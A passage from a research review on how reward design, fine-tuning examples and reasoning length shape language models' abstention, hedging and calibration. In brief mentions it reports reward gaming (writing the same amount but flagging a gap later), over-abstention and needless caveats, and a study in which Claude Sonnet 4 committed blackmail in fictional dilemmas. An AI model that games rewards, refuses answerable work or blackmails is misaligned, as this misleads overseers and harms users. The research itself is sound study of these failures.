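Their human study was meant to show how much effort an unanswerable question should take. They recruited 126 people online and excluded the 43 who failed an attention check. Each person saw six questions, half of them unanswerable, from a set of 24 mathematics and common-sense questions. After seeing examples of both kinds, participants clicked "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or what was missing. Participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones. They spent about the same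 time on both kinds, and on mathematics they were, if anything, slightly faster when the question had no answer. The study gives only a rough benchmark because each person saw just three unanswerable questions.

Their SURE reward (short for "sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency") charges for reasoning that continues after the model has noticed a gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correctness − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

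Here n is the number of sentences in the trace. A second language model identifies the first sentence that mentions missing information, and k is that sentence's position. Correctness is 1 for a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero.

Suppose a question is unanswerable and the model notices this at sentence 10. The reward then depends on what it does next:

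- It stops at sentence 12 and abstains: 1 − 0.5 × 2/12 ≈ 0.92.
- It reasons until sentence 40 and abstains: 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 ≈ 0.63.
- It reasons until sentence 40 and guesses: 0.5 − 0.5 × 30/40 ≈ 0.13.

One weakness of the formula is that a model that guesses without ever mentioning the gap earns 0.5, more than one that mentions it and then guesses. A model could also raise its reward by writing just as much but mentioning the gap later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this second problem and did not find it. Three of the four models they trained mentioned the gap about as early as before, and the fourth mentioned it sooner.

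They compared SURE with a plain correctness reward and with one that also deducted points for every token beyond a set length. All three used the same training data, about 60% of it unanswerable. The table gives averages for the four models, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Tokens, unanswerable questions | Tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
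|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

SURE improved abstention on unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average and shortened traces by 44%. The 4-billion-parameter models trained with SURE could still reason longer when a prompt stressed that the task was very important. They wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions, while those trained with the length penalty wrote only 103 more.

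Training on correctness alone increased abstention more than SURE did. On most kinds of AbstentionBench question, the smaller models abstained correctly 69% of the time before training, 77% after SURE and 85% after correctness-only training. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore teach abstention quite well if the training data includes unanswerable questions and the checker counts abstaining on them as right. SURE's advantage is that it shortens the traces with little loss of accuracy.

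Including answerable questions in the training data and penalizing false alarms should limit over-abstention. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B, the SURE version still over-abstained at a rate of 18.4%, compared with 33.3% for a competing method that uses a probe to cut the reasoning short and then tells the model to abstain.

These results also show that leaving a question open can take less reasoning than answering it. In the prednisone example, a model only has to notice that the owner has not given the dog's weight.

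### Rewarding agreement in meaning

Preference training can make repeated samples agree even when the answer is wrong, which leaves an operator with no warning. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, try to make agreement informative again. The model attempts each question eight times, and each attempt earns

reward = correctness + w × bonus.

The bonus for a correct attempt is the share of the other seven attempts with the same meaning, and for a wrong attempt it is the share with a different meaning. The weight w rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

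If five of eight attempts correctly answer "Paris", each of the five agrees with four of the other seven attempts and gets a bonus of 4/7 ≈ 0.57. If the three wrong attempts all say "Lyon", each disagrees with five of the other seven and gets a bonus of 5/7 ≈ 0.71. If they name three different cities, each disagrees with all seven and gets the full bonus of 1. Training therefore encourages the model to vary its wrong answers while agreeing on the right one.

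Yu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, this time without supporting paragraphs, and tested them on four sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average calibration error was 0.19 after ordinary correctness-reward training, 0.16 with the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues, and 0.11 with the agreement reward. The chance that confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one was 0.77, 0.70 and 0.83, in the same order. The agreement reward's advantage may come partly from the measurement, since they measured agreement across 16 samples but took stated confidence from a single reply.

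Accuracy improved less than it did when training rewarded correctness alone. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, instead of to 31%. The weight may be one reason. Late in training, an attempt that agrees with no other earns 1 if it is right and 1.2 if it is wrong, so a rare right answer to a hard question can earn less than a unique wrong one. Without the correctness term, accuracy fell to about 3%, because a model can then earn full marks by giving a different wrong answer every time.

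This method doesn't make the model decline or hedge, so the user still sees a plain answer unless the operator samples several and withholds those with little agreement. By contrast, a Mistral 7B model trained with an earlier method, Rewarding Doubt, which scores only the stated confidence, declined 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions. Such a reward encourages declining because a non-answer counts as wrong, so a model that reports zero confidence in it gets a nearly perfect score.

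### What developers say they want

Developers also describe in writing how their models should handle doubt. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes, such as wrong medication doses.

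These instructions carry less weight than some others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions as guidelines, which are defaults that a model can set aside when the context suggests it should. The rule against lying ranks higher, and only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can change it.

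In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also lists needless caveats among the failures of an overcautious model.

A training reward has to specify how much doubt should lead a model to leave a question open, which a phrase such as "as appropriate" does not. In the mathematics experiment, this choice changed how often the same model abstained, from 6% of problems with a penalty of 1 to 34% with a penalty of 10.

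Models have often fallen short of these aims in tests. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, 1,273 medical exam questions with "I don't know" as one of the options. No model ever abstained, even when the prompt set a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer. But on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100. Newer models also fall short, by guessing too much or abstaining too much. In the tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra still guessed on about half of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not get right, while Claude Opus 5 often abstained on Arctic questions even though the right answer was among the options.

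Outsiders can't easily check such aims against the companies' own reports, since recent ones have left out calibration results.

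## What fine-tuning examples teach about uncertainty

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example replies, whether they are true or false, confident or doubtful. So what a model learns about uncertainty at this stage depends on which replies the developers pair with which questions.

### Facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" The right answer was Hubbard County, but before fine-tuning the model had guessed Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

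Training can make "Hubbard County" more likely in two ways. The model can memorise the fact, which takes many repetitions, or it can learn to answer such questions with an unqualified place name, which is easier because every similar example supports it. In the second case, the model also learns to name a place when it doesn't know the right one.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that for questions it can't answer, a model learns a blind guess, the mix of replies that best fits those examples as a group. In one of their training sets, the right answer to every unfamiliar multiple-choice question was B or C, equally often. Spreading probability evenly over four letters gives an average loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, while splitting it between B and C gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the model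 can halve its loss without learning any of the answers. As new questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C.

They then trained three versions on trivia questions, with these results on unfamiliar questions:

- Trained on the right answer to every question, the model mostly gave wrong answers.
- Trained to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, it mostly replied "I don't know".
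- Trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but not matched to unfamiliar questions, it used the phrase about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The amount of doubt in the training examples matters less than which questions it is attached to. The same example can be good training for one model but teach another to give confident answers that its knowledge doesn't support. This often happens when a small model is trained to imitate a large model's factual replies.

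### Damage to facts the model already knew

Gekhman and colleagues measured how well PaLM 2-S knew each fact before training. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking the most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then trained separate copies of the model on equally large sets of facts from each category, and either stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked or continued for 50 passes through the data.

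| Facts used in training | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, stopped early | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the well-known facts wrong. In mixed training sets, the unknown facts did little harm if training stopped early, because the model had not yet memorised most of them. Training on partly known facts gave the best results, apparently because it taught the model to produce answers it had previously given only some of the time.

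The models in the table answered every question, so the experiment measured a loss of accuracy but could not detect a loss of hedging. The results are still often cited as evidence that training a model on new facts makes it guess without hedging. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to ordinary forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible cause, that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that has memorised "Hubbard County" might then give it as the answer to a question about somewhere else.

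### Adding doubt to the examples

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this lowered the share of test questions the model answered from 100% to 58.7% and raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. Per hundred questions, it gave about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. After 50 passes through the training data, the model still answered 55.6% of the questions, with the same accuracy.

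Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, kept the right answer in every example and added a statement of confidence. They first asked the original model each training question, then ended the example with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. After training, the model answers a question and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure.

R-Tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters declined to answer 87–99% of the questions in three test sets. All the questions were unanswerable, for example because they had false premises or involved invented concepts. Models of the same sizes with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1–35%, even though their prompt allowed them to refuse. Because the sets had no answerable questions, these figures measure abstention recall but don't show how often the models refused needlessly.

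A variant of the method needs no answer key. It samples ten answers to each training question from the original model and marks the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as "unsure". In all 12 comparisons, a model trained on these labels ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than sampling an ordinary fine-tuned model ten times at test time. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring, since ten answers allow only a few levels of confidence. Still, a developer can apparently do the repeated sampling once, during training, instead of every time the model gets a question.

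These results all come from models that are now old. Llama 3's developers later took care to match fine-tuning examples to what the model had already learned, according to Gekhman and colleagues. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports newer evidence from Claude models trained on material about Anthropic's constitution, either as documents or rewritten as questions and answers. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer claims about it. The researchers suspect that training on unfamiliar facts in a chat format can teach the assistant to make things up. This explanation fits the earlier experiments, but the researchers did not test it separately.

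### Examples that teach longer reasoning

Example replies can also teach a model how to work through a problem before answering. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two 3B base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the same reinforcement learning on the Countdown number game. Both started with similar low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Even before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches far more often than Llama.

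The researchers then primed Llama with 1,000 worked Countdown problems before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions and had instructions to use particular habits, such as backtracking. The primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Three further tests help to explain why:

- Examples with the right habits but only wrong answers worked as well as examples with right answers.
- Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at about 30–35%, so the gain did not come from length alone.
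- After priming with several habits together, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened two others, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

Priming makes the useful habits common enough to earn rewards, which raises what Gai and colleagues call reasoning accessibility. This helps explain Gandhi and colleagues' wrong-answer result, since the examples only had to supply the habits and the later rewards favoured attempts that reached the target. The result doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless in training without a later reward stage.

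In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only imitation. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Without forcing the model to reason longer, they saw accuracy rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on graduate-level science questions. Only 53.6% of the example solutions were correct, according to their grader.

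Picking the 1,000 examples at random, by length alone or by diversity alone lowered AIME accuracy by around 30 percentage points on average, while using all 59,000 candidates brought no substantial gain. With only 1,000 examples, fine-tuning probably taught the model to use mathematics it already knew in longer solutions.

The same selection may have taught it not to abstain. For more than 600 of the 1,000 examples, the researchers kept only questions that two Qwen models had failed to solve, including the model they were about to train. If Kang and colleagues are right, such examples teach a model how to respond by default to questions beyond its ability, and these examples showed a long trace followed by a definite answer. This could be one reason a follow-up model, s1.1, abstained much less on AbstentionBench than the Qwen model it came from. No one has tested this explanation, for example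 by adding unanswerable questions to the 1,000.

### Whether an imitated "wait" is real reconsideration

A model that copies traces full of "wait" and "let me check" could learn to reconsider its answer, or only to write the words. The experiments on priming suggest that it can learn to reconsider. Llama solved about twice as many problems after learning to backtrack, and placeholder text brought no such gain. But those scores came after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so favours checks that work.

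The evidence on imitation alone is weaker. The s1 model became much more accurate, so its longer traces must help somewhat, but this doesn't show that the sentences beginning with "wait" are responsible. Some of the doubt in s1.1's traces also seemed routine. A model can also reconsider without using such words. Late in reinforcement learning, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the target.

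Researchers could use the truncation method to test whether "wait" marks real reconsideration. They could force an answer just before and just after each "wait", in a model trained only by imitation and again after reinforcement learning, and see whether the answer changes more often there than around other sentences.

### Examples that teach clarifying questions

Raters usually compare single replies, and a clarifying question looks incomplete beside a confident answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead judged each question by the answers it led to. If three users ask "Who played Annie?" and each has a different film in mind, naming one actress satisfies only one of them. Asking which film they mean satisfies all three if the model knows all the casts. If it knows only one cast, asking satisfies no more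 users than answering, and the method breaks the tie in favour of answering directly. Whether the training label favours asking therefore depends on whether the model can use the user's reply.

The researchers first fine-tuned three base models on clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then trained them using DPO with these labels. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which are higher when a system gives users the answers they expected without adding wrong ones.

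| Training | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Ask, imitation only | 25.9 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| Ask, DPO with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| Ask, DPO with labels from later turns | 32.8 | 33.9 | 36.5 |

The labels from later turns clearly beat the ordinary reward model, but the advantage of asking over answering is probably inflated. For Llama 2, the score rose by 11.4 points on ambiguous questions and by 12.9 points on unambiguous ones, where there was nothing to clarify. GPT-4 played the users and could see the answer each one expected. Replies that contained the answer were rejected, but others could still have hinted at it.

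Choosing when to ask was much harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. A separate classifier reached 59.0%, but using it to decide when to ask gave a slightly lower F1 score. So asking does not always help on the questions that people call ambiguous.

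### Side effects of training a style

Developers can also unintentionally change how often a model abstains. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter Korean replies with fewer lists. In the main version, the median reply shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then tested the model on 8,139 socially loaded questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, so the correct choice was "unknown". The original model chose something other than "unknown" on 18.6% of them.

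Han trained on the same 519 prompts with different versions of the replies, three times each:

| Example replies | Average change in questions answered | Range across three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original long replies | −1.5 points | −1.6 to −1.4 |
| Original replies, cut short | −0.5 points | −0.9 to 0.0 |
| Short, rewritten in the new style | +0.8 points | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Short, with hedges and questions kept | −0.5 points | −2.5 to +1.7 |

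The model trained on the new style answered 2.3 percentage points more of these questions than the one trained on the long replies (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6). The effect is small, but it came entirely from the form of the examples.

The loss of hedges is an obvious possible cause. Truncating the long replies reduced the share containing a clarifying question from 33.7% to 8.7%, and the share containing a hedge from 51.5% to 23.5%, because replies tend to give the answer first and the qualifications later. But results for the short replies that kept their hedges varied widely between runs, so Han could not tell which feature was responsible.

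The new style also removed warnings from investment advice, such as the warning that customers could lose their money. By a strict automatic check, the model included the expected statements 27.6% of the time before style training and 6.1% afterwards. When Han assigned both versions the same reply length, the gap fell to 3–5 percentage points at 400 characters or more and disappeared at 200 or fewer. The model therefore dropped the warnings mostly because its replies had become shorter, not because it had lost the ability to write them. Han could not confirm afterwards which version had produced each set of investment replies, so this result is less certain than the one on abstention.

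### How far the lessons carry

Fine-tuning examples can affect a model's accuracy on subjects they don't cover. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, memorising some kinds of facts the model didn't know, such as where places are, also lowered its accuracy on kinds of fact absent from the training data. The estimated harm was about a third as large as on the kinds it had trained on.

Training a model to express uncertainty generalizes less predictably. On subjects outside their training data, R-Tuned models were better than ordinary fine-tuned models at ranking right answers above wrong ones in four of six comparisons and worse in two. The model that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned to write "I don't know" used that answer much too widely and declined most school mathematics problems.

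Kutasov and colleagues found that explanations helped training generalise, though they studied misconduct rather than uncertainty. They tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would commit acts such as blackmail in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the assistant's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of Claude advising people on their own dilemmas matched the best result from 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios, and did better on a broader audit.

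What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report that identical fine-tuning can lead two models to adopt different values if they first trained on different documents about how they should behave. What a model learns in one setting also may not carry over to others. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

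Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey measured hedging, so applying their findings to it is a guess. To test it, researchers could train one copy of a model on plain "I don't know" replies and another on replies that explain what information is missing, such as the dog's weight in the prednisone example. They could then compare the two on answerable and unanswerable questions about subjects that were not in the training data.

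## How inference compute affects the answer and the doubt

More reasoning usually makes a model's answers to hard questions more accurate. Its effect on doubt is less consistent. In some tests it made a model's confidence more realistic, and in others it made the model answer more of the requests it should have declined.

### Ways to control how much a model reasons

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways of using more computation: sampling several answers in parallel, extending or revising one line of reasoning, and letting the model adjust how long it reasons.

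- A token cap, or reasoning budget, changes only when the reasoning stops, unless the prompt mentions it.
- Forced continuation prevents the model from stopping. When the model tries to end its trace, the software removes the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model keeps writing. The earlier reasoning stays the same.
- An effort setting, such as "low" or "high", changes both the reasoning and when it stops.
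- Repeated sampling, often followed by a majority vote, changes neither the content nor the length of any single trace.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that s1 reached 57% accuracy on AIME 2024 with forced continuation, at about 7,300 reasoning tokens, compared with 50% when it stopped by itself. They found that such gains eventually flatten out, or that the model runs out of room for more text. They also score each control by how often the reasoning stays within the chosen limits, a measure on which a cap gets 100% by design.

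Telling a model about a limit works much less well. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, told Qwen3-14B that it had at most 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens for its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens with the smallest limit and 3,925 with the largest. Only 1.9% of traces stayed within 512 tokens when that was the limit. The prompt shortened reasoning by 12–17% overall, but the size of the stated limit made little difference. Probes could read the limit from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, but mostly not after the reasoning had begun.

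### Comparing answers at the same length

If a control shortens a trace, the model may have found its answer sooner or may just have stopped sooner. To tell these apart, Carlon and colleagues ran a model on the same question under two conditions and compared the runs after the same number of reasoning tokens. They kept the answer from any run that had already finished and forced an answer from the others by taking the option letter with the highest probability. They used 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro.

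The table shows Qwen3-14B's results on MMLU-Pro without any instruction about length. The accuracy of the finished runs follows from the other columns.

| Reasoning allowed | Still unfinished | Right, unfinished runs | Right, finished runs | Right, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50.4% | – | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 80.6% | 52.4% | about 92% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 31.0% | 50.3% | about 80% | 70.8% |
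| 8,192 tokens | 5.8% | 51.7% | about 78% | 76.6% |

With no limit, the model got 76.8% right, so it had made nearly all of the gain by 8,192 tokens. The model finishes easy questions first, so the unfinished runs cover harder questions as the limit rises. Their accuracy stayed at about 50%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning helps only once the model finishes. Because harder questions take longer, a long trace suggests that the answer is more likely to be wrong, even when the extra reasoning helped. The runs that finished within 512 tokens were right far more often than those that needed longer.

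At matched lengths, stating a token limit did not consistently improve Qwen3-14B's accuracy, with changes ranging from −0.9 to +2.0 percentage points. Carlon and colleagues got a larger gain with the instruction "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." When they stopped every run at 512 tokens, this instruction raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%, partly because 36% of runs had finished by then, up from 20%. Accuracy was also 2.7 points higher in the pairs where neither run had finished, so the instruction seems to have changed the reasoning as well as its length. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was only one point and could be due to chance.

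### What an effort setting changes

The effort setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss models affects the text from the beginning. A simple classifier identified whether a trace came from low, medium or high effort from its first 64 tokens with 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Lower-effort traces opened with more digits and mathematical symbols and mentioned fewer alternative approaches.

Carlon and colleagues let each model finish at low or medium effort, then cut its high-effort trace for the same question to the same length. Each pair of columns below compares the finished trace with the cut one.

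| Model and test | Low effort, finished | High effort, cut to match | Medium effort, finished | High effort, cut to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA-Diamond | 55.9% | 41.4% | 64.9% | 47.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 43.3% | 72.4% | 54.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 65.0% | 41.4% | 68.5% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 75.5% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 54.9% |

The finished lower-effort answers were better by 14.5 to 26.3 points, but this doesn't mean that low effort produces better reasoning per token, because the comparison is always made at the point where the lower-effort run stopped. By then that run had an answer ready, while the high-effort run was usually still working.

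When both runs were stopped at 512 tokens, gpt-oss-120b was 19.0 points more accurate on GPQA-Diamond at low effort than at high effort. Pairs in which only the low-effort run had finished contributed 15.8 of those points. The other 3.2 came from pairs in which neither run had finished, and the difference within that group could be chance. The pattern was similar in the other comparisons.

High effort can still give more accurate answers when the model has time to finish, so it makes sense for an operator who can wait, while low effort makes sense for one with a tight deadline. These results cover one family of models on multiple-choice questions, though the finished lower-effort answers also did better in a smaller test on open-ended mathematics.

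More reasoning after a mistake helps only sometimes. In another experiment, Carlon and colleagues took reasoning traces in which Qwen3-14B had ended with a wrong answer and cut them partway through. When the model had to answer at once, it was right in 20–30% of cases, depending on the test and where the trace was cut. When it could continue reasoning at length, it was right in 27–38%, but it returned to its original wrong answer in 36–56%.

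### Confident errors after a short trace

At low and medium effort, gpt-oss's finished answers were right more often than its answers from high-effort traces cut at the same length, but the wrong ones showed little doubt. In 80–100% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and test, gpt-oss gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000. This happened in only 0.3–25% of the wrong answers from the cut high-effort traces.

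Part of the difference probably comes from the method. A finished trace usually states its answer, so the model only has to copy the letter, whereas an unfinished trace may end while the model is still comparing options. The near-certainty therefore doesn't rule out uncertainty during the reasoning. But an operator who used these probabilities to decide when to withhold an answer would miss most of the errors.

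### More compute and the decision to answer

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) used an answer's probability to decide whether to accept it, and got better results with more reasoning. They gave the 30 problems of AIME 2024 to s1 and a 32B version of DeepSeek R1, and fixed the length of the reasoning at between 500 and 8,000 tokens by forcing the models to continue or cutting them off. They then applied a separate rule, accepting an answer only if its probability was above a threshold of 0, 50% or 95%.

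When R1 reasoned longer, its average confidence in its correct answers rose, even though it was also solving more problems. With a high confidence threshold for answering, a short budget produced very few answers, nearly all of them right. A longer budget produced more answers, sometimes with lower accuracy, but it can still give a better score. Suppose a model answers 5 of 30 problems and gets all 5 right, then answers 15 with a longer budget and gets 12 right. Accuracy on the answered problems falls from 100% to 80%, but if each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, the score rises from 5 to 12 − 3 = 9.

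The penalty also changed how R1 and s1 compared. They improved at similar rates when errors weren't penalized, but R1 did much better at large budgets when each error lost a point and the threshold was 95%.

The experiment used only 30 problems, all solvable. The rule that withheld answers was outside the model, so the results show that longer reasoning can make a model's probabilities more useful to an operator, but not that it makes the model more likely to say "I don't know".

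### More compute and stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure, including some comparisons on factual questions where they were less accurate.

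Most of these pairs also differ in their training. Qwen3-32B should give a cleaner comparison, because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. However, its published scores with reasoning on are identical to those of a different model, QwQ, on every test, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove parts of the model's reasoning traces, then asked the model for an answer and a confidence level based on what was left. The table shows the results on trivia questions. In the last column, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

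| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answers ranked above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 72.7% | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Without hedging words | 72.6% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged but quadrupled the calibration error. These steps made the model's confidence more realistic, with little effect on which answer it gave. In one trace, the model's answer was "Cleisthenes" at every point, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it ruled him out. Some of the text that models write after their answer is fixed may therefore help them judge how far to trust it.

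Without the hedging words, the model became overconfident and almost always chose a confidence level of about 95% or 65%. But its answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% were generally wrong, so its confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Ordinary models also became better calibrated after seeing three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4-32B's calibration error on trivia fell from 0.15 to 0.03, and two other models improved less. Forcing a reasoning model to continue with "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration, so the benefit seems to depend on what the model considers as well as how long it writes. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still rarely reported confidence below 55%, even though it got about half the questions wrong on a harder factual test.

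### Longer reasoning with worse answers

Accuracy can also fall as reasoning gets longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find such cases. In one type of question, they stated that you have an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned for longer. When the distraction was Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning.

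In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with their grades largely corrected this.

The researchers either asked for a particular amount of reasoning, or sampled five attempts at each question without mentioning length and compared the shorter attempts with the longer ones. Accuracy fell more with length under the second method. On the fruit questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest, but it did not fall like this when the researchers asked for a particular amount of reasoning.

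When a model chooses how long to reason, its longer attempts are often worse, probably in part because it writes more when it is already confused. The length is then as much a result of the problem as a cause. Tests that request a set amount of reasoning are therefore better evidence of whether longer reasoning does harm, and their results were mixed. On logic puzzles, longer attempts were usually worse when the models chose the length, but asking for more reasoning helped some models. Standard arithmetic tests showed no decline. The models are old, and Gema and colleagues looked for tasks that would cause trouble, so their results don't show how common the problem is.

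### Long reasoning about missing facts

Fan and colleagues tested school mathematics problems with a missing number, on which reasoning models usually wrote two to four times as much, and questions with more obvious gaps. One set contained formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" On these, DeepSeek R1 wrote 4,757 tokens on average and withheld an answer in only 6% of cases. GPT-4o wrote 338 tokens and withheld an answer in 70% of cases.

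R1 did much better on problems that described one thing and asked about another, such as a story about cookies followed by "How many pencils does she have?" It withheld an answer in 84% of these, while GPT-4o did so in 96% with about a sixteenth of the text. R1's difficulty therefore depended on what made the problem unanswerable. A question about pencils is clearly unrelated to a story about cookies, but a problem with an undefined variable may look like ordinary algebra that needs more work.

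After noticing that facts were missing, the models often reread the question repeatedly and guessed at what the user meant. But this study compares different models rather than the same model at different reasoning lengths, so it shows that missing facts lead to long reasoning without showing that long reasoning causes the failure to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute their reasoning models' weaker abstention to training, which also leaves open what would happen if an operator changed only the reasoning length.

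### Robot instructions that no plan can satisfy

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, did vary the effort setting within one model. Their benchmark pairs 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 faulty instructions. A model has to say what it would do as a robot with a camera and a gripper. It should decline or ask for clarification when, for example, someone requests a rubber duck that isn't there. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained at these rates:

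| Problem with the instruction | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to an object that isn't there | 12.7% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Doesn't specify the object or place | 17.7% | 8.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Needs an ability the robot lacks | 25.6% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 24.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 16.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% | 17.2% |
| Assumes something false | 3.0% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
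| All instructions, including three smaller groups | 14.2% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 9.8% |

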